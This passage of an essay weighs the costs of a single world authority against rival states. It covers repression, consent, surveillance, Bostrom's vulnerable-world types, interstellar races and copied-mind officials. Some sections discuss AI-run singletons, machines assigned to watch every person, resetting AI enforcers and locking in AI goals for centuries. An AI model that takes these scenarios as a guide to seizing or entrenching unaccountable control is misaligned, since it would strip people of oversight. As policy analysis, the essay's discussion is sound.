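This shows that a government can repress protest and promote a new technology at the same time, but not that repression raises output overall. The study counts software products rather than measuring national income, and facial recognition is unusual because the police are natural customers for it. The study also doesn't measure what people stopped saying or attempting once the cameras were up. Beraja and colleagues warn that other costs of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful business, could outweigh the benefit.

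Rulers can also save on repression by controlling what people believe. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that many modern dictators stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent. They censor or buy off the informed minority and avoid open violence because it would suggest they were failing. Guriev and Treisman's book *Spin Dictators* (2022) places 13 percent of the dictators who took power in the 1970s in this group, and 53 percent of those who took power in the 2000s.

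This method needs fewer prisons, and a ruler who depends on looking competent has a reason to keep the economy growing. But when the economy does badly, the ruler has to hide it, which makes the mistakes harder to correct. Many of these rulers also let their critics emigrate, which is cheaper than jailing them, but a singleton couldn't do this because there would be no other country for them to move to.

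### A world with no outside

Bostrom lists several ways in which having independent states limits the damage a bad government can do. A stagnating state may fall behind its competitors, or other states may invade it or intervene. Some of its people may leave. Discoveries made abroad eventually reach it, and more successful societies give its reformers a model to copy. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton.

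The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes the economic case in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017). He argues that competition for businesses, investment and skilled workers gives governments a reason to avoid excessive taxes and try better policies. Britain in the nineteenth century, the United States in the twentieth and later the fast-growing economies of East Asia gained from such policies, and other countries could learn from them. Somin also values voting with your feet. People deciding where to live have a good reason to find out which government is better, because their choice determines which one they get, whereas a single ballot almost never decides an election.

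If the end of this competition slowed world growth by even a tenth of a percentage point a year, output would be about 2 percent lower after 20 years, and from then on the shortfall would exceed the saving on arms each year.

Not all competition between governments is useful, though. In a later version of the essay for the Cato Institute, Somin criticises a planned 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies because it would weaken tax competition. But companies often respond to low taxes by moving profits on paper without moving their factories, which shifts revenue from one treasury to another and wastes the accountants' work.

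A singleton could also let its provinces compete by running their own schools and setting their own taxes and business laws, with people free to move between them. Only about 4 percent of the world's people now live outside their country of birth, partly because countries restrict immigration. Somin grants that a world government could widen people's choices by removing those barriers, but he doubts that it would, since many governments restrict movement even within their own borders. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies as insurance against stagnation. Such a singleton would have to let its provinces publish embarrassing comparisons, which it would be less willing to do if it governed badly.

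### Would a world regime need less repression?

Suppressing dissent could also take fewer resources if there were no other countries. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course largely because their own leaders lost faith in the system, and that the prosperity of freer countries helped destroy that faith. A world regime would have no richer neighbour to make its officials or people doubt the system. Somin, drawing on Caplan, adds that new technology might extend rulers' lives and help them screen possible successors for loyalty.

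An attractive neighbour can draw away a regime's people. About 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, according to Lichter and colleagues. The government then built the Berlin Wall and ordered soldiers to shoot anyone who tried to cross illegally. A world regime would have no neighbours, so it would save the whole cost of such a border.

Foreign examples do not always weaken a dictatorship, however. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that East Germans who could receive West German television were more satisfied with life under the regime than those who could not, probably because they watched it mainly for entertainment. People can also rebel without any foreign model. Chinese peasants repeatedly rose against their dynasties, mostly over taxes, hunger and corrupt officials, and people could have the same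 grievances under a world regime.

Caplan's argument is more convincing about officials than about the public. Soviet leaders read secret reports that compared their economy with the American one and were hard to dismiss. The leaders of a world regime could compare their results only with the past or with provinces they also governed. They would spend less on suppressing doubts about the system but would be slower to notice that it was failing, so lower spending on police could come with a larger loss of output.

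### Obedience without much force

Supporters of world government can reply that all these costs arise only when people reject the authority. The political scientist Margaret Levi, in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), explains why an accepted government needs less force. She argues that most people pay their taxes if they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too. She calls this "quasi-voluntary compliance" because people choose to pay, but the government can punish those who do not. The punishment partly serves to reassure the willing majority that nobody is taking advantage of them.

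Compliance of this kind takes few resources to maintain, but it can collapse quickly because each person's willingness to obey depends on how many others do. Suppose 70 percent of people obey a world authority as long as at least 60 percent of others do. Another 20 percent obey only if at least 92 percent do, and the last 10 percent only if at least 95 percent do. At first everybody obeys. Then a corruption scandal leads 6 percent of the population, all from the last group, to stop obeying. Compliance falls to 94 percent, so the rest of that group stops too. That leaves 90 percent, which is too few for the second group, and compliance settles at 70 percent.

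If policing each person who refuses costs $1,000 a year, the cost would be about $490 billion a year if 6 percent of the world's population refused. If 30 percent refused, it would be $2,460 billion, more than the $2,310 billion that an 80 percent cut in military spending would save at market exchange rates.

Tax records suggest that consent explains only part of people's obedience. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans pay about 85 percent of their tax voluntarily and on time, although it audits well under 1 percent of individual returns. But employers report wages to the tax office and withhold the tax, and people understate that income by only about 1 percent. They understate income that nobody else reports by more than half. Much of the compliance that might look like consent therefore depends on the tax office having good information. A legitimate world authority would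 need fewer prisons, but it would still need records and inspectors.

A world authority could also ask people to consent to less by leaving most decisions to the provinces under a federal system, which would lower Alesina and Spolaore's diversity cost. The European Union works somewhat like this. It employs about 60,000 people, spends about 1 percent of its members' income, and relies on national courts and police to enforce most of its laws. But its members keep their own armies and are free to leave, as Britain did. A world authority could not let a province leave and rearm, which would make membership harder to accept.

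Somin doubts that federal limits would last. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the central government's powers have grown over time, especially during crises, and politicians who defend local powers while in opposition often stop doing so once they take office. A world authority would face the same pressure to expand its powers, and there would be no foreign government to object.

Bostrom's barely visible machine singleton would take the federal idea further. People would usually have little to protest about, and an authority that policed only weapons could ignore almost everything they said. However, the kind of compliance Levi describes depends on people seeing that the ruler keeps its promises and that others obey. If the machine worked out of sight, people would have no record by which to judge it when it did intervene. Such an authority would cost little to run because it rarely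 needed people to obey, not because they had consented to it.

### Can a whole world consent?

Even a minimal world authority could not avoid some disputes. A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, controls the allocation of territory, so it would have to decide who governs Kashmir and Jerusalem, or at least enforce the present lines. In places like these, a large group will probably reject the authority whatever it decides.

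Voting would do less to secure consent to a world authority than it does inside a country. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population and about a quarter of its output. If every person had one vote, Americans would pay a large share of the taxes but have little say in how the authority spent them. If votes were allocated by wealth, most of the world's people would have good reason to refuse consent. A constitution could limit both taxes and votes, but each side would have to trust the other to respect it.

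Levi's *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997) describes what can happen when a permanent minority loses that trust. The Canadian government had promised French-speaking voters that it would not conscript men to fight overseas in the Second World War. In 1942 it asked voters nationwide to release it from the promise. About 80 percent of voters outside Quebec agreed, but more than 70 percent in Quebec refused. The majority prevailed, and many French Canadians resisted the draft. Canada was a prosperous democracy with only two main language groups. A world authority would govern many more, so it could expect many such votes.

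Voters would also know less about what they were consenting to. Since one vote rarely decides an election, people have little reason to study politics, and Somin points out that following policy for the whole world would be even harder than following it for their own country. A person in Ohio can't easily tell whether the authority is treating people in Uttar Pradesh fairly, or vice versa.

India gives some reason for optimism. It governs more than a sixth of the world's people, who speak hundreds of languages and follow several major religions, and it has held competitive elections for most of its history since independence. It drew its states largely along language lines and let them run their own schools and police, which removed some of the grievances that might have broken it up. Still, India has fought long insurgencies in Kashmir and the north-east, and its central government keeps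 about a million paramilitary police. It also has the memory of a shared national movement and rivals across its borders, and a world authority would have neither.

On this evidence, an authority that did very little could probably keep the consent of most of the world, but almost any design would lack consent in some regions. The budget cost of those regions would be bearable, at the $635 billion a year estimated above if they held 10 percent of the world's people. The larger risk is that an authority established by consent could later rule without it.

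Somin illustrates that risk with a democratic world government that has a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance that this happens within a century is 63 percent, not the 37 percent he gives, which is the chance that democracy survives. If a world dictatorship cost 10 percent of output, as Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate implies, and nobody could ever remove it, the expected loss would equal the whole saving on arms after about 22 years. With Eberhardt's smaller estimate, it would take about 45 years.

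Independent democracies also collapse, so only part of this loss would be additional. But many of them have later recovered, often helped by foreign examples or pressure, which a world state would not have. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of dictatorship within a century would be under 10 percent, and the expected loss would stay below the saving throughout. Whether a world government formed by consent saves resources overall therefore depends heavily on how long its constitution lasts, and no constitution has yet been tested in a world without other states.

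## How would more destructive weapons and settlement in space change the balance?

The estimates so far assume roughly today's weapons and a population confined to one planet. If new weapons made attack cheaper relative to defence, both systems would cost more. Rival states would have to buy more forces or accept a greater risk of war, and a single world authority would face a greater threat from rebels, lone plotters and breakaway provinces. Which system's costs rose more would depend largely on who could use the weapons.

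In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom sorts dangerous technologies by how they would lead to disaster. A "Type-1" vulnerability lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, as in an imaginary world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A "Type-2a" vulnerability gives powerful states the means and an incentive to devastate civilisation, for instance because whoever strikes first escapes retaliation. Some of his remaining types cover accidents, and others cover harm that builds up from many small actions, such as pollution.

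Whether a weapon creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Losing half of output for ten years costs five years' output, so a one in 200 chance of that loss each year is an expected loss of 2.5 percent of annual output. States now spend the same share on their militaries.

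Bostrom argues that Type-1 vulnerabilities require very effective policing inside every state, that Type-2a vulnerabilities require global governance, and that some technologies would require both. He does not compare what a singleton would pay with what rival states would pay. The three cases below are inferences from his types, and their figures are invented.

### If only states have the weapons

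In Fearon's model, peace lasts only if each state does better by keeping its own output than by attacking. In the earlier example, two states each produce 100 a year and spend 10 on arms. If a surprise attack would succeed 90 percent of the time, the attacker could expect to gain 180, compared with 90 from staying at peace. The attacker would have to lose at least 90 in the process to be deterred, so each state needs weapons that can survive a first strike and do enormous damage in return.

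During the Cold War, the superpowers bought nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, but Bostrom points out that some ways of protecting them were expensive or dangerous. For a time, the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which cost a great deal and raised the risk of an accident. Hardened missile silos were safer, but a country with enough of them to guarantee retaliation could also threaten a first strike. Submarines worked better because an attacker could not expect to find them all. If new sensors could track every submarine, it might be impossible to restore deterrence, however much a country spent.

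A singleton could ban the weapons and inspect the places that could make them. It would not need to watch everyone, since only large organisations could build them. Bostrom suggests that the singleton might also keep a nuclear arsenal in case a province tried to rearm. A singleton removes the largest share of the costs in this case.

Treaties could in principle save much of the same money. Bostrom estimates that eliminating all or most nuclear weapons during the Cold War could have saved more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. More domestic surveillance would not solve the problem either, because the danger comes from governments. Bostrom thinks it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have relied on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

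*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do worst when attacking is neither very easy nor very hard, so their costs do not necessarily keep rising as attacking gets easier. The model does not cover a weapon that can destroy both sides.

### If individuals have them too

Every government would then need to conduct close surveillance, whether or not it had rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that any civilisation that wants to survive has to spend resources on preventing worldwide destruction. A singleton would still save on arms and, to a small extent, by not duplicating monitoring systems.

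One state that refused to monitor its people could also endanger everyone else. If one person in a million would use the weapon whatever the penalty, a state with 1 percent of the world's population would contain about 82 such people. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if its reasons are respectable, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Other states would have to persuade, pay or invade it. A singleton could impose monitoring itself, but would have to deal with any resistance.

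Popular consent would reduce this expense less than it reduces the cost of ordinary policing. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would need one user or 100,000 to devastate civilisation. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of willing users matters only if the number needed falls in the narrow range between the new total and the old one. A popular authority would therefore still have to watch almost everyone.

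### If defending is easier than attacking

Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. Two equal rivals could then both make deep cuts, since neither could conquer the other without a large and visible build-up. But a world authority would need three times the strength of any province that fortified itself. If a province with a tenth of world output spent 3 percent of its income on defences, the authority would need a force costing 0.9 percent of world output. If attackers needed ten times the defender's strength, the force would cost 3 percent of world output, which is more than states now spend on their militaries.

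The authority could try to stop provinces from fortifying themselves. That would be harder than banning missiles, because deep shelters, air filters and secure software all have peaceful uses. It could also let a rebellious province go because the province couldn't conquer anyone, but the authority would then no longer be a singleton.

The table gives rough estimates for the three cases, as percentages of world output. Under offense dominance, rivals are assumed to double their military spending and face a one in 200 yearly chance of a devastating war. The singleton is assumed to keep a fifth of that force and face a one in 1,000 chance of an equally bad civil war. Where individuals have the weapons, both worlds are also assumed to face a one in 250 chance that somebody evades surveillance and devastates civilisation.

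| | Arms or residual force | Expected losses | Surveillance and inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only states have the weapons: rivals | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Only states have the weapons: singleton | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Individuals have them too: rivals | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 10.7 |
| Individuals have them too: singleton | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Defence is easier: rivals | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
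| Defence is easier: singleton | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The singleton removes 79 percent of these costs when only states have the weapons and 58 percent when individuals have them too, although the absolute saving is slightly larger in the second case. When defence is easier, the singleton nearly doubles the costs. Most of the benefit in the first two cases comes from assuming that civil war would be much less likely than war between states, an assumption Waltz would dispute.

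The table omits agency cost and the output lost because people are afraid. If individuals can cause mass destruction, rival states would also have to watch their own people closely, so much of this loss would occur with or without a singleton. If individuals can't, the loss would be an added cost of a singleton that chose to watch everyone anyway.

### Would a very rich society find stability cheap?

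Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could also make society so rich that stability becomes "a more attractive purchase". If everyone lived in great comfort, giving up a few percent of output to prevent disaster would hurt much less than today.

They also argue that many of the costs of stability would be largely fixed. A society might have to set up central enforcement of international agreements, or reorganise its government so that inspectors could continually check its most important AI systems. After that, making these changes last for centuries instead of decades might cost little more, though they concede that other factors could raise the cost. A dominant power could also begin with enough stability for a few decades and extend it later.

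Leaders might want an unusually stable system for selfish reasons. AI that thinks much faster than people could compress many years of invention and political upheaval into one, so anyone hoping to stay safe and in power for a normal lifetime would need that stability.

Economic growth strengthens the case for a single world authority if the authority's running costs stay fixed. Suppose that it costs $3 trillion a year to run and saves 2 percent of world output in arms spending. At today's output of about $115 trillion, it saves $2.3 trillion, which leaves a net loss of $0.7 trillion a year. If the economy were ten times as large and rivals would still have spent the same share of it on arms, the authority would produce a net saving of $20 trillion a year. But if its running costs also grew tenfold, there would be a net loss of $7 trillion a year.

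Some costs are fixed, such as writing down the authority's goals and testing the first copy of a machine. The cost of watching people rises with population, not with output. Finnveden and colleagues expect trusted machines to outnumber people so heavily that assigning one to watch each person would take only a small part of the world's productive capacity. Watching AI workers is a bigger problem, because a much larger economy would probably have many more of them. Finnveden and colleagues' argument about costs is strongest if the authority can trust most of its machines.

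Their main claim, however, is that very long-lasting stability is feasible, which matters little until we know what it would require. If the only workable method sacrificed 99 percent of what a civilisation could otherwise achieve, few people would want it. Some measures would take few resources at any scale. For example, an authority would need to store 25 copies of only its goals and a few other crucial files, which would be a much lighter burden than copying all its data. A ban on research that might change its machines' values could require a far greater sacrifice.

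Greater wealth would make a singleton easier to afford, but it would not necessarily make one cheaper than rivalry, because rivals could afford larger armies too. A singleton would gain that advantage from growing wealth only if its costs grew more slowly than the cost of arms.

### A race to the stars

A very rich society might settle other solar systems, and independent powers could then waste resources by racing one another. The economist Robin Hanson models such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists send out "seeds", ships able to found a new colony, which travel between "oases" such as stars. Each new colony grows for a while and then sends out its own seeds. The first seed to reach an oasis gets it, because property rights are hard to enforce against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

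The number of seeds from each colony that survive the journey to the next oasis is

R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has to spend after building its launcher, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip. R grows the longer the colony waits.

Suppose that each seed takes one unit of resources and that one seed in 1,000 survives. A colony that waits until it has 10,000 units can expect ten survivors. A colony that launches with only 1,000 units can expect one survivor, but it gets ahead. Colonies that launch even earlier die out. After many generations, the leaders are therefore the colonists who go as fast as they can without dying out, and on average only one of the seeds each colony launches founds another colony. In this example, the other 999 are lost, along with nearly everything the colony produced.

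Competition also makes sturdier ships extremely valuable. If the danger is the same in every light-year and only one ordinary ship in a trillion survives, a sturdier design that halves the danger lets one in a million survive. Colonists at the front would then spend up to a million times as much on each sturdier ship.

Hanson compares colonisation to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take too long to exploit. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations, at least if they keep their ancestors' preferences. Hanson developed the model partly to explain how a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our region and left so much starlight and matter unused.

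Bostrom lists avoiding this race among the advantages of a singleton, and cites Hanson's model as predicting that the race would happen without a singleton. But the prediction also depends on Hanson's other assumptions, particularly that nobody can enforce claims to unsettled stars and that colonists compete for long enough for the fastest to take over the front. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. That era would probably have to come before the first ships left, since even a singleton would struggle to catch them.

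In a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman questioned how much a race to settle space would waste. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, the "Locusts", who care only about spreading quickly, and the "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can spread just as aggressively at first and turn to creating happy lives once they have reached the most distant galaxies available. Their ships only have to carry some extra instructions, which he thinks might slow them by a trillionth. At that rate, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years, and chance events along the way would matter far more.

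In an endless universe, even that tiny handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround them. But cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end. Shulman also argues that error correction would let digital colonists keep their original goals far more reliably than living things preserve their genes.

If Shulman is right, an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe settled entirely by Eudaimonians. A singleton could then at most double happiness. Under Hanson's assumptions, it could save nearly everything that colonists at the front would burn. In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it would be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person with enough of it.

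Longer journeys between settlements would give evolution much less chance to change colonists' aims. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, so there are many generations in which the fastest colonists can win out. Colonists would need 100 million generations to cover ten billion light-years in jumps of 100 light-years, but only ten generations in jumps of a billion light-years.

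### Could settled stars defend themselves?

Patient colonists would save little if they had to spend everything on guarding what they had claimed. Attackers seem to have the advantage in Earth orbit. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, attributes this to advances in weapons, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking other countries' satellites.

Conquest over much longer distances looks harder. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay by Beren Millidge on the problem of stopping. The attackers' home can help launch an invasion ship, but the ship has to carry all the fuel it needs to slow down at the other end. Ignoring relativity, the standard rocket equation gives

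mass at launch / mass on arrival = e^(v/u)

where v is the ship's speed and u is the speed of its exhaust. If the ship travels twice as fast as its exhaust, it needs about 7 tonnes at launch for each tonne that arrives. At four times the exhaust speed, it needs about 55 tonnes. The defenders are already there and have a whole solar system's resources to use.

Attackers who only want to destroy things do not have to stop at their target. A laser beam arrives without warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam. But as 80,000 Hours points out, someone firing from the Andromeda galaxy would be aiming at where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that kept changing course.

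Distant rivals could therefore probably defend their territory with fairly few resources if they kept their most valuable assets moving. Large structures that had to stay near a star would be easier to attack. A colony rebelling against a singleton would have the same advantages, so interstellar space resembles the case in which defence is easier than attack. A singleton would save little on interstellar armies and would benefit mostly by preventing the race.

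### Governing across light-years

Distance also limits what an authority can supervise.

| Place | Time for a message from Earth and a reply |
|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Nearest star | 8.5 years |
| Far side of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across | up to 200,000 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years |

News of a rebellion on Mars would reach Earth much sooner than news from Wuchang reached Beijing in 1853. News from the nearest star would take almost 200 times as long as the news from Wuchang did, so anyone enforcing the law there would have to act for years without instructions.

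Sending troops would take longer still. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 42 years to reach the nearest star, so they would arrive about 47 years after the rebellion began. In the earlier example of a province that secretly rearmed, a one-year delay required a reserve costing 20 percent of today's military spending. If a colony of the same relative size could rearm for 47 years, the reserve would cost more than nine times today's military spending by the same calculation. Even at almost the speed of light, the delay would be 8.5 years and the reserve would cost 1.7 times today's spending.

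A garrison at the star could respond at once, but the authority could not easily supervise it. If the garrison became independent while still within Earth's reach, the authority would no longer be a singleton. Bostrom allows for many singletons in the universe, but only if they are too far apart to affect one another.

Finnveden and colleagues think that AI systems with stable goals could solve the problem of distance. Each expedition would carry the same goals and pre-agreed rules for settling differences if two groups later met. The authority would also have to stop anyone else from leaving, unless its own colonists had already claimed everything within reach. An authority that wanted only to outlive the Earth could settle a few nearby stars and stay in touch with the colonies, with delays of a few years.

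### Officials who are copies of one another

One way to give distant officials the same aims is to copy them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He calls a group of such copies a "superorganism" if each member is willing to be deleted to further their shared aims.

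An authority could save the mind of a person who had been tested and found trustworthy, then staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies, perhaps one for every resident. It would regularly replace the copies in service with fresh ones, much as it might reset an AI enforcer. A garrison at a distant star could carry the saved version and replace its own staff without asking for permission.

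The same method could help rivals cooperate. Two countries that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams, with copies loyal to each side. Secure software would protect the inspectors from tampering, and each could independently warn the world about a violation. They would be able to send only short, public messages, and the software would regularly return them to an earlier state, so neither country would have to fear that they were collecting military secrets. Shulman thinks more and more superorganisms could join such a system until it became a singleton.

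Before that happened, copied minds could make rivalry more dangerous. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy but would lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might accept the loss because it could make new copies once it had rebuilt its computers. In Fearon's terms, it would lose less by attacking, so peace would be harder to maintain. Shulman expects superorganisms to try to form a singleton before they spread into space, after which forming one might be impossible.

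Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that sharing values is harder than Shulman assumes. Teams and companies often manage it, but nations do so much less often, and he sees no reason why copied minds would extend it to a whole civilisation. Even people who want the same thing can coordinate badly. The parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, and their values may change along with their skills. Finding and correcting those changes could take a lot of resources.

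He also thinks frequent replacement would hold back innovation. The copies that did best at different tasks would have learned different things, and there might be no easy way to combine their knowledge in one mind. He argues that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. A copy could agree before its creation how many resources it would start with and that its life would end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself.

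The disagreement is hardest to settle for colonies around other stars. Contracts work best when a court can enforce them, and even the nearest colony would wait at least eight years for a reply from a court on Earth. Shared aims would therefore be more valuable there. However, officials there would also face the least familiar conditions, so replacing them with fresh copies would lose more of what they had learned. If each copy needed a week to catch up, officials replaced every month would spend 23 percent of their time catching up. Replacing them once a year would reduce that to 2 percent, but it would give their aims much longer to change.

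A singleton could avoid the problem by forbidding anyone to leave the solar system. Enforcing the ban might take fairly few resources if starships needed large launch facilities that inspectors could easily find. But people would give up everything they could have done with the resources of other stars.
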